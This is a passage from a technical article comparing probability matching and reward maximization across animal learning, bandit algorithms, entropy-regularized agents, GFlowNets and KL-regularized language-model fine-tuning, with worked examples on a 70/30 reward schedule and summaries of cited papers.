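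B's share approaches zero, but the total number of B choices keeps growing. With η = 0.1, the learner makes about 58 B choices between updates 10,000 and 100,000, and about 58 more between 100,000 and 1,000,000.

Many practical versions subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, before each update, as GRPO does with its group average. Failures then have an effect, since an unrewarded choice of A lowers z. However, subtracting the same fixed number from both payoffs leaves their difference at 0.4, so the average equation and its long tail stay the same. A failure of A also moves z only in proportion to q, which becomes tiny as the policy approaches exclusive choice. Under the linear reward-penalty rule, by contrast, a failure of A when p is near 1 lowers p by nearly the full α. This is why one rule that responds to failure keeps choosing B indefinitely and the other gradually stops.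 (Many papers give each option its own logit. With the same η, this doubles the speed, and B's late share becomes 1.25/(ηt).)

### When learning reaches the better option

The equation for q describes average progress, but a run of lucky rewards from B can still push an individual learner in the wrong direction. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that such setbacks are temporary for a softmax policy with a separate logit for each option. If no two options have the same average reward, the probability of choosing the best option is certain to approach 1 with any constant learning rate.

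The proof depends on the same slowing down that produces the long tail. Suppose a learner chose B every time. Each reward would raise B's logit only in proportion to A's probability, so A's probability could fall no faster than about 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all future choices is infinite, so the learner is certain to try A again. Because it keeps trying both options, the average push toward A eventually outweighs the accumulated noise. Under linear reward-inaction, A's probability can fall geometrically, so the corresponding sum is finite and the learner may never return to A. The lecture note *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (2004), written for Sebastian Seung's course at MIT, presents both updates. REINFORCE applies the change to the log odds, while linear reward-inaction applies the same change directly to p.

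The guarantee does not cover how long learning will take. Suppose the one-logit learner has a learning rate of 10 and starts at 50/50. Its first reward has a 30% chance of coming from B, which would move z from 0 to −5 and reduce A's probability to 0.7%. One reward from A would then move z almost to +5, but further rewards from B keep lowering A's probability. About one in ten of these learners would still not have received a reward from A after a million choices. About 3% of all runs would therefore look permanently stuck on B, even though the theorem guarantees that they will all recover.

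Simulations in *Small steps no more* show similar delays. Learners chose among four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 for a million steps. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs did well, and the lost reward fell roughly as 1/t. One run in ten at a learning rate of 100, and three in ten at 1,000, were still far from the best average reward at the end. The paper notes that some faster methods, such as *natural policy gradient*, do not have the guarantee when they learn from sampled choices, because they move toward exclusive choice so quickly that they can settle permanently on a worse option.

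Researchers measure the effect of slow learning by *regret*, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. On the average path above, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, because B choices become rare. Noise can make it grow much faster. Lattimore (2026) reports in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that with two options, regret can stop being logarithmic once the learning rate exceeds the difference between their average rewards, which is 0.4 in the 70/30 example. Any fixed learning rate leads to the best option eventually, but the proof of logarithmic regret needs a small one. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same for a continuous-time version of the problem.

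Adding more options makes the safe learning rate smaller. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyzes a case with two good options, whose payoffs differ by a small amount Δ, and many bad ones. The bad options quickly lose probability to the two good ones. Unless the learning rate is around Δ² or smaller, one of the good options, chosen more or less at random, then takes nearly all the probability before the learner has had time to tell the two apart. If Δ is 0.01, Δ² is 0.0001. The paper also shows that a learning rate somewhat below this scale keeps regret low in ordinary step-by-step learning.

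These results assume that the learner can adjust each option separately. A neural network uses the same weights for many outputs, so making one output more likely can change the probabilities of others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version in which two shared parameters control the logits of four options paying 9, 8, 7 and 6. In one arrangement, the learner reaches the best option from any starting point. In another, it can get stuck on the option paying 8, even with exact payoffs and no noise. From there, every small change in the parameters moves the policy toward the options paying 7 or 6, so the learner would have to pass through worse policies to reach the option paying 9.

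In the second arrangement, no setting of the shared parameters ranks all four options in the correct order. Lin and colleagues identify such a ranking as a key requirement for guaranteed success, but it is not sufficient. In another example, with three options whose rewards are 12, 8 and 4, the shared parameters can reproduce the rewards exactly, yet from at least one starting point the learner never reaches the best option. What a language model's shared weights can represent is much harder to determine, so the two-option theorem does not guarantee that the model will reach its highest-reward behavior.

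### Why the same rules match on interval schedules

If R_A and R_B are the options' current average rewards per choice, the average REINFORCE update to z is

ηpq(R_A − R_B)

Like melioration, this update compares the average returns of the two options, and it stops when they are equal or when the policy chooses only one option. The policy therefore reaches the same results as under melioration, choosing A about 84% of the time on the interval version of the 70/30 example and nearly 100% of the time on the ratio schedule.

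*The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) shows this with a related method. An *actor-critic* learner estimates the reward it will get and adjusts its choices based on whether the actual reward is higher or lower. It comes to prefer the better option on ratio schedules and matches on interval schedules, even in variations where matching earns less than the maximum reward.

REINFORCE's update also has a statistical interpretation. The *covariance* of two quantities measures how far they tend to rise and fall together. If a variable equals 1 when the learner chooses A and 0 when it chooses B, its covariance with reward is

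pR_A − p(pR_A + qR_B) = pq(R_A − R_B)

This is the average REINFORCE update without the learning rate. In 2006, Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung proved more generally that learning settles where choices satisfy the matching law if changes in the connections between neurons depend on the covariance between reward and the neural activity that drives those choices. When every option in use has the same average return, reward no longer covaries with choice, and the connections stop changing on average.

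A brain may not calculate the covariance exactly. The calculation requires subtracting the average from either the reward or the neural activity. In *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, Loewenstein (2008) studies what happens if this subtraction is inexact. In one simulation, leaving in 10% of the average made a connection grow steadily unless the model limited its strength. The effect on choices was much smaller and moved them toward undermatching, the pattern that animals usually show. Subtracting too much also caused undermatching. Errors in the subtraction could therefore partly explain why animals' choices depart from the matching law.

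### Ignoring the effect on later rewards

Equalizing the average returns of the two options does not always maximize total reward. Seung's note explains how REINFORCE can account for the later effects of a choice by keeping an *eligibility trace*, a short record of recent choices. With no memory beyond the current choice, the learner matches. With a longer trace, a reward also makes A more likely to be chosen if the learner chose A more often than expected over the last several choices. The learner's updates can then reflect that choosing B now makes the next choice of B less likely to be rewarded.

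In the earlier example that paired a ratio schedule for A with an interval schedule for B, a learner without a trace settles at the matching share of about 18% B, while one with a long enough trace moves toward the better share of about 8%. The trace also adds noise, because each reward now affects the credit given to many earlier choices, most of which did not influence it. Seung argues that matching is a useful approximation to maximizing because a learner that matches learns faster and copes better when conditions change. On the plain 70/30 schedule, earlier choices have no effect on later rewards, so a trace adds noise without changing the policy that is eventually learned.

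Sakai and Fukai show that this explanation of matching extends beyond REINFORCE. A small change in the policy affects average reward by changing how often the learner chooses each option, and it may also change how much reward each option gives. They prove that any method that seeks the point where average reward stops improving will produce matching if it leaves out this second effect. Melioration and actor-critic learning are two such methods. Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each option and calculates its choice probabilities from those estimates, does not generally match.

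One of their examples shows how much reward a learner can lose through this omission. Option 1 always gives a reward if the learner's previous choice was option 2, and never does if it was option 1. Option 2 gives a reward 20% of the time after option 1 and 40% of the time after option 2. If each choice is independent of the last, the two options have equal returns when the learner chooses option 1 on 75% of trials, and the average reward is 0.25. Choosing option 1 on 25% of trials would raise the average to 0.45, because the learner would usually have chosen option 2 just before.

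Strict alternation earns even more, 0.60, but a learner that ignores its previous choice cannot alternate. If the learner takes that choice into account, the payoffs in each situation no longer depend on its overall policy. Sakai and Fukai prove that the simple matching strategy can then find the best behavior, unless it gets stuck at a worse stopping point. They think animals match because they do not know which parts of their past affect the next reward.

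### A test in fruit flies

*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) tested the covariance theory in fruit flies. Each fly chose between two arms of a Y-shaped arena, each with a different odor. If a reward was waiting in the chosen arm, a pulse of light activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons when it reached the end. As on an interval schedule, a reward stayed available until the fly collected it. Eighteen flies each completed three blocks of 80 trials, with different reward probabilities in each block. Their choices followed the matching law with slight undermatching.

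In the part of the fly brain that learns about odors, a connection changes when an odor signal and a dopamine signal arrive together. This change reflects the covariance of the two signals only if at least one of them is measured relative to its average. REINFORCE does this by comparing each choice with its expected probability. Rajagopalan and colleagues proposed that flies do it by comparing each reward with the reward they expect. Models that included this comparison predicted the flies' choices better on average than models without it. The exceptions were mostly flies that deviated further from matching.

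They then tried to remove the comparison by activating reward-related dopamine neurons directly instead of the sugar-sensing neurons. This should produce the same signal however much reward the fly expects. Without the comparison, every reward changes the connections in the same direction, until those for both odors reach their limits. The model predicted that flies would then choose the better odor only about 75% of the time when the other was never rewarded, and about 50% of the time when the reward probabilities were 80% and 20%.

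The flies' choices leveled off close to both predictions. Each test used only eight flies, so the 80/20 test, which found no clear preference, could have missed a small one. Direct activation may also differ from natural reward in ways other than the missing comparison. Still, in another experiment with changing reward probabilities, the model without a comparison predicted the choices of 26 flies better on average. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that flies learn by comparing rewards with their expectations. On the 70/30 ratio schedule, the same rule would lead them toward choosing only A.

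## Agents built to keep exploring or to sample in proportion to reward

REINFORCE keeps choosing B for a long time only because it learns slowly. Designers sometimes want an agent to keep trying poorer options, to check whether one is better than it seemed or to get a variety of good answers. Three common designs do this, and how often each chooses B depends on different features of the problem.

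### Random exploration

An *ε-greedy* agent estimates each option's average reward. It picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. With two options, half of the random picks go to the worse one, B. Once the agent has ranked the options correctly, it therefore chooses B with probability ε/2, or 5% of the time when ε = 0.1.

The rewards affect this share only through their ranking. B gets 5% whether its reward is 0, 0.3 or 0.69, and more training does not reduce the share unless the designers lower ε.

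### A bonus for entropy

Another design rewards the agent for being unpredictable. *Entropy* measures how spread out a policy is. If the agent chooses A with probability p and B with probability q, the entropy is −p log p − q log q, which is 0 for exclusive choice and 0.69 at 50/50. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, the agent maximizes average reward plus entropy multiplied by a strength τ. On the 70/30 schedule, this total is

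0.3 + 0.4p + τ(−p log p − q log q)

Increasing p raises the reward at the rate 0.4 and changes the bonus at the rate −τ log(p/q). The two effects cancel when

p/q = exp(0.4/τ)

In general, each option's probability is proportional to exp(reward/τ). The split is 60/40 at τ = 1, 88/12 at τ = 0.2 and 98/2 at τ = 0.1. It is 70/30 only when τ = 0.4/log(7/3), or about 0.47. (A KL penalty has a similar effect, but it pulls the policy toward the reference policy instead of an even split.)

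For the one-logit REINFORCE learner, the bonus changes the average update to z from 0.4ηpq to ηpq(0.4 − τz). The log odds of A then stop rising at 0.4/τ, so B never disappears. If τ is small, training may end long before the learner reaches that limit, and B's share will mostly reflect how long training lasted. At τ = 0.05, B's final share would be 0.03%, but with η = 0.1 the learner would need about 75,000 updates to reach that share even without the bonus.

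Sabes and Jordan's *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching* (1995) uses this objective. Despite the title, the target is proportional to the exponential of reward, not to reward itself. They wanted the spread mainly for exploration and suggested starting with τ around 1 and lowering it as performance improves. At τ = 0, their update is the same as REINFORCE.

They tested the method on networks made of several small predictors, called experts, with a gate that chose among them. On a task that needed only one expert, REINFORCE always ended up using one, while their method with τ = 1 used all three about equally. On a task that needed two, their method succeeded in every run and REINFORCE succeeded in 48%. In almost all of REINFORCE's failures, only one expert was still active. Keeping several experts in use prevented the learner from settling too early on a poor solution.

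### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards themselves. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced the method for problems such as drug design, where chemists want a varied batch of promising molecules to test. The agent builds each object step by step, and the method treats the possible steps as pipes carrying water. Each finished object receives a flow equal to its reward, and at every earlier point the flow in must equal the flow out. An agent that chooses each step in proportion to the flow through it then produces each object with probability

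reward of the object / total reward of all objects

With rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the total flow is 1.0 and the split is 70/30 by design. Raising the rewards to a power makes the agent more selective. Squaring them, for example, gives 84/16.

The three designs respond differently when the payoffs change.

| Payoffs of A and B | B's share with ε = 0.1 | B's share with an entropy bonus, τ = 0.47 | B's share in proportion to reward |
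|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.07 and 0.03 | 5% | 48% | 30% |
| 7 and 3 | 5% | 0.02% | 30% |

With an entropy bonus, the split between two options depends on the difference between their payoffs, so rescaling the rewards changes it, whereas proportional sampling depends only on their ratio. A 70/30 split at one set of payoffs could come from either objective. Multiplying both payoffs by ten and retraining would show which one produced it, because the split would change only under the entropy bonus.

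Proportional sampling also depends on what counts as one option. Suppose 10 possible texts give answer type A, each with a reward of 0.7, and 100 give answer type B, each with a reward of 0.3. The total rewards are 7 and 30, so B gets 81% of the probability. The flow method avoids counting an object more than once when there are several ways to build it, but it still counts different texts as separate objects, even when they give the same type of answer.

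Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, prove that when rewards are random, a standard GFlowNet samples in proportion to exp(average of log reward) instead of the average reward. Zero has no finite logarithm, so designers have to give failures some small positive reward, and its size affects how the GFlowNet divides its choices. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0.1, the 70/30 schedule produces a split of about 72/28. If a failure is worth 0.001, the split is about 94/6. To get a 70/30 split, designers would have to supply the average rewards directly or use a method such as Zhang and colleagues', which learns the whole distribution of rewards and samples in proportion to its average.

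In practice, training may also miss the target. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) found that GFlowNets trained on too few examples tend to choose high-reward objects less often than they should. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) points out that training can reduce its measured error by changing which examples the agent samples, without bringing the policy closer to the target.

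### FlowRL

Researchers have used GFlowNet training to fine-tune language models. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), the task was to produce random integers with equal probability, and the reward for each integer was its target probability. GFlowNet training matched the target distribution, while PPO, a standard reward-maximizing method, did not.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied the approach to mathematics and programming. They argue that methods such as GRPO concentrate on the most common successful line of reasoning and neglect others that also work. FlowRL instead aims for

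new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(15 × normalized reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the reward is normalized within each group of rollouts, as in GRPO. A small extra network estimates the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training then reduces the squared difference between the logarithm of each answer's current probability and the logarithm of its target.

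Two changes make this workable for answers of up to 8,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues divide each answer's log probability by its length, because very long answers otherwise made updates unstable. They also reweight rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. Without this reweighting, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

Zhu and colleagues describe the goal as sampling answers in proportion to their rewards, but their formula takes the exponential of 15 times the normalized reward, so the target odds rise very steeply with reward. On the 70/30 schedule, A's normalized reward would exceed B's by at least 0.8 on average in large groups. If the reference policy chose the two equally often, the target odds would be at least exp(12), or about 160,000 to 1. Dividing by length makes the preference even stronger, because the same gap then applies to the average token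 instead of the whole answer. FlowRL can preserve variety among answers that earn the same reward, but it would nearly eliminate an option that is rewarded less often.

The accuracy results are good overall. Each figure below is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
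| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

FlowRL did better than all the other methods compared on three programming benchmarks. But on the AMC 2023 problems, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues measured variety by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how much the solutions to competition problems differed. FlowRL's score was nearly twice that of PPO, the next best. This is reasonable evidence that FlowRL's solutions were more varied, but a diversity score does not show how often the model used each method or whether those shares matched the target.

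### When randomizing is the best policy

On the 70/30 ratio schedule, the best policy is to choose A every time. More generally, if an agent can observe everything relevant to its choice, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any other. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) describes two situations in which an agent does better by randomizing.

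An agent may have to look for something in a fixed but unknown place without being able to remember where it has already looked. Suppose a cookie is in jar A with probability 0.7 and jar B with probability 0.3, and stays there until the agent finds it. If the agent looks in A with probability p and in B with probability q on each try, it needs 0.7/p + 0.3/q tries on average.

| Chance of looking in A on each try | Average number of tries |
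|---|---|
| 100% | infinite |
| 95% | 6.7 |
| 70% | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.92 |
| 50% | 2.00 |

An agent that always looks in A never finds a cookie in B. The best probabilities of looking in A and B are proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, or about 60/40. Probability matching does no better here than tossing a coin. On the ratio schedule, by contrast, each choice has a newly drawn outcome, so there is no fixed target that an agent could miss forever by always making the same choice. An agent with memory also doesn't need to randomize, since it can look in A and then in B, which takes only 1.3 tries on average.

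An entropy bonus with τ = 1 produces the 60/40 policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability that the cookie is there. Eysenbach and Levine confirmed this kind of result in simulations with five options. They suggest it may help explain why maximum-entropy methods work well when the true goal is uncertain. However, any policy that uses both options is best for some set of beliefs. The 88/12 split from τ = 0.2, for example, would be best if the agent were 98% sure of A. The proof does not show that a designer's actual problem has this form, or how to choose a reward that gives it that form.

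The other situation involves an opponent who can change the rewards after learning the agent's policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose to an opponent who has noticed. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximizing reward plus entropy is the same as maximizing the worst reward that such an opponent could impose, for one particular set of possible rewards. With payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 and τ = 1, the opponent can hold an agent that always chooses A to 0.70, but an agent that splits its choices 60/40 is sure of about 1.21. (It can exceed 0.7 because every reward in the set is at least as high as the original.)

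Eysenbach and Levine also suggest that these advantages may explain why people and animals match probabilities. They treat probability matching and maximum-entropy learning as equivalent, but the two produce the same choice rates on the 70/30 schedule only when τ = 0.47. An explanation of why animals randomize would still have to explain how often they choose each option.

### What trained agents did

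Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022), in *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, compared two families of learning methods without an entropy bonus. Policy-optimization methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, adjust choice probabilities directly, while Q-learning methods choose using estimated rewards. The tasks included labeling images, recommending songs and choosing advertisements. Policy-optimization agents tended to concentrate on fewer options during training, while Q-learning agents used a wider range.

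In the simplest experiment, agents earned a point for correctly identifying a handwritten digit. For most of training, the policy-gradient agent did not guess 2, 7 or 8. Every correct guess raised that digit's score for all images and lowered the scores of the other nine, so digits rewarded early crowded out the rest. The Q-learning agent changed only the score of the digit it had guessed, moving it toward the reward it received. Both agents solved the task in a similar time.

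The Q-learning agent could show this wider range without randomizing, because Dereventsov and colleagues averaged each policy over many situations before calculating its entropy. In the digit experiment, the Q-learning policy always gave the same answer to a given image, and the variety came from giving different answers to different images. On the 70/30 schedule, where the situation never changes, such a policy would choose A every time once it had ranked A higher.

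Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) ran a closer test of the matching law in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, on many short choice problems. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. They kept its weights fixed during testing, so it could adapt to a new problem only through its internal activity.

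One task, based on an experiment with monkeys, used the same kind of interval schedule as the 70/30 example, with two baseline reward probabilities that always added up to 0.5. After about 15,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 500 more, including some with payoffs not used in training. Its choices closely resembled those of the monkeys. Wang and colleagues call this "probability matching", but their graph compares the ratio of choices with the ratio of rewards obtained, which is a test of the matching law.

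The agent's sequences of choices suggested that it was repeating a cycle of one trial on the poorer option and a roughly fixed number on the richer one, rather than simply randomizing in those proportions. Houston and McNamara showed in 1981 that the best policy on schedules like this has that form. On the interval version of the 70/30 example, the best such cycle is four choices of A followed by one of B. It earns 0.768 per round, compared with 0.734 for the best random mixture. A receives 80% of the choices and supplies 78% of the rewards, so a completely predictable policy can come close to satisfying the matching law.

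The same kind of network behaved differently on ratio schedules. Wang and colleagues trained it on problems with fixed reward probabilities, then tested it on options rewarded 75% and 25% of the time. The network tried both and then moved toward the better one. This took longer when the probabilities were 60% and 40%. So the schedule determined whether the network kept mixing its choices or came to strongly prefer one option, as it did for pigeons.

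Deep reinforcement learning agents have also learned when to leave one patch of food for another, a task that does not test matching directly. In *Adaptive Patch Foraging in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2023) found that agents came close to the best policy for this task, after allowing for how much the agents discounted later rewards.

### What remains after training

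Developers can switch off exploration in an ε-greedy agent by setting ε to zero. The agent then always chooses the option it ranks higher, so B's share falls from ε/2 to zero in situations where it ranks A higher, but it chooses B every time where it has mistakenly ranked B higher.

An entropy bonus affects learning only during training, but the probabilities it produced remain in the weights. An agent trained to the optimum at τ = 0.2 will keep choosing B 12% of the time if developers sample from its policy, but will never choose B if they always take its most likely action. Eysenbach and Levine note that many papers on maximum-entropy learning test agents only the second way. Always taking the most likely action would also make a 70/30 GFlowNet choose A every time.

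Developers usually sample from language models, but the sampling settings can shrink B's share. Zhu and colleagues tested FlowRL at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. If a model chose between A and B with a single token, this temperature would turn a 70/30 split into about 80/20 and a 90/10 split into about 97/3. In the second case, the cutoff would then remove B completely.

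An agent can also learn to explore. Wang and colleagues' network still tried both options in each new problem after its weights were fixed, because it had learned during training to use early choices to find out which option was better. How much it explored depended on the rewards it had received so far in that problem.

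## Fine-tuning a language model when one answer is rewarded more than another

Unlike an entropy bonus, the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning favors the reference policy, which is rarely an even split. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy. Let r(y) be the average reward for answer y. Writing out the divergence turns the whole expression into an average, over answers drawn from π, of

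r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

To find the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the optimum because solving the equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the previous expression cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

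The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* scores higher than every other policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof for AI agents.

For any two answers, Z cancels, and the optimum gives

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The log odds of A therefore start at their reference value and shift by the reward gap divided by β.

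### Three examples

On the 70/30 schedule the reward gap is 0.4. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the log odds of A are 4. A is then about 55 times as likely as B, a split of about 98/2. At β = 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, B's share would be about 0.005%. This example assumes that whether an answer earns its point depends on chance. The next section covers the case where it depends on the answer's text, so that successful answers of both kinds earn the same reward.

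In RLHF, the rewards come from a model of people's comparisons. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The reward gap is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Dividing the gap by β raises these odds to the power 1/β. With equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy gives A 60% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

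Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% for the majority's choice, and a 51/49 split becomes 60/40. At β = 0.01, the 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

In the third example, the reference policy gives an off-target answer a probability of one in a million, and that answer earns 0.1 more reward than every other answer. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. The probability is only about 12 in a million at β = 0.04, but above 99% at β = 0.005. It reaches one half at β = 0.1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0072.

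Training can approach this optimum only if it samples the answer. A run that draws 100,000 responses to this prompt from the reference policy has about a 10% chance of sampling that answer at least once.

The KL penalty is a weak safeguard here because it grows only logarithmically as the behavior becomes less likely under the reference policy. Moving all the probability onto a one-in-a-million answer produces a divergence of 13.8 nats. For a one-in-a-billion answer, the divergence is 20.7 nats, only 50% more. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the reference policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory may matter in practice, although they consider current systems too weak to show the predicted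 failure exactly.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the off-target example, the prior is one in a million and the evidence favors the answer by 22,000 to 1, so the posterior is about 2%.

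They point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer or answers with the highest reward. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because maximizing reward does not favor keeping a range of answers. In their view, the penalty solves the problem by training the model to match a target distribution, which explains why fine-tuned models keep some of the original model's fluency and diversity.

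*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularization prevents collapse. It shows that the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. This is correct, but the probability can be negligible because, in Bayesian terms, a modest difference in reward counts as overwhelming evidence when β is small. On the 70/30 schedule with β = 0.01, B's share at the optimum is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

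### Concentration in the optimum itself

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula but find that, under common settings, even unlimited computation and perfect optimization would produce a concentrated policy. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another. Collapse can therefore be the correct solution to the problem developers set, in which case a better optimizer would reach it more reliably.

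They checked this on a small policy with 100 possible tokens, trained for 3,000 steps from a uniform start. With a weak penalty, the policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. With a strong penalty, it covered more of the good tokens but also gave more probability to bad ones. No setting of β gave high probability to every good token while avoiding the bad ones.

Another of their examples had two groups of good tokens, or *modes*. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05. The other had a reward of 1.0 but a log reference probability of only −5.95, so the reference policy chose it about one-seventh as often. The two are equally likely at the optimum when the reward gap divided by β equals the gap in log reference probability:

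β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

As predicted, the trained policy's preference flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula also gives the odds at other settings.

| β | Odds of the higher-reward mode against the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion to 1 |

The same β can thus preserve a familiar but lower-reward answer on one prompt and nearly eliminate it on another, depending on the reward gap and the reference probabilities. Reducing β shifts the policy from answers that are likely under the reference model toward answers with higher reward, and both are common only within a fairly narrow range of β.

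Their proposed remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), picks a good answer that is likely under the reference policy, then adjusts the reward of every other answer whose reward is above a chosen threshold so that the optimal policy gives them all the same probability. They tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. On a separate set of creative questions, the best version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the original model. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so this is only moderate evidence of more variety. If an off-target answer scored above the threshold, MARA's optimal policy would also give it the same probability as the most familiar good answer, however rare it had been before training.

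### The direction of the penalty

In an older explanation, the cause is the direction of the KL penalty, which matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual *reverse KL* averages over answers drawn from the new policy, so the policy can drop an answer with little penalty. *Forward KL* averages over answers drawn from the reference policy, and it becomes very large if the new policy gives almost no probability to an answer that the reference policy often produces. Researchers therefore often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", and some have proposed replacing reverse KL with forward KL.

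GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the model is too simple for its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL tends to select one peak and forward KL tends to spread across both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks with either divergence. When forward KL is the penalty in reward maximization, it also produces a different target:

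π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this target can also be concentrated or spread out, and that β and the rewards matter more than the direction of the penalty. For the 70/30 schedule with equal reference probabilities, the two formulas give the following shares.

| β | B's share with reverse KL | B's share with forward KL |
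|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ % | 1.2% |

Both penalties lead to strong preferences when β is small, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' main point. But as β shrinks, B's share falls exponentially under reverse KL and only roughly in proportion to β under forward KL. B can therefore appear in about one case in 80 under forward KL but too rarely for anyone to see under reverse KL. In the later conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they describe the penalty's role as "more nuanced" and list its type among the things that determine the target.

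It is not always clear which penalty a training run applies. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies a common estimate that does not enforce the penalty at any value of β. It also compares KL directions in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, and finds that they give similar trade-offs between reward and divergence from the reference. It suggests this is because the model stayed close to its reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. The direction could matter more with longer training.

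*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty opposes it but needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which moves the policy toward sampling in proportion to reward, as in a GFlowNet. The diagnosis is compatible with the formula for the optimum, in which reward differences push the policy to concentrate and β determines how much the penalty can resist.

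### Preference collapse and preference matching

When raters disagree, developers may want the model to reflect the disagreement. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it *preference collapse* when training virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

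Their explanation focuses on the reference policy. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the reference policy's odds. If raters prefer A by 60/40 and the reference policy favors it by 90/10, the result is about 93/7. If the reference policy instead favors B by 90/10, the result is about 14/86, so the model usually gives the answer that fewer raters prefer. The optimum matches the raters at β = 1 only if the reference policy gives both answers the same probability. Slocum and colleagues emphasize the other cause, which is that a small β exaggerates the majority preference even when the reference policy favors neither answer.

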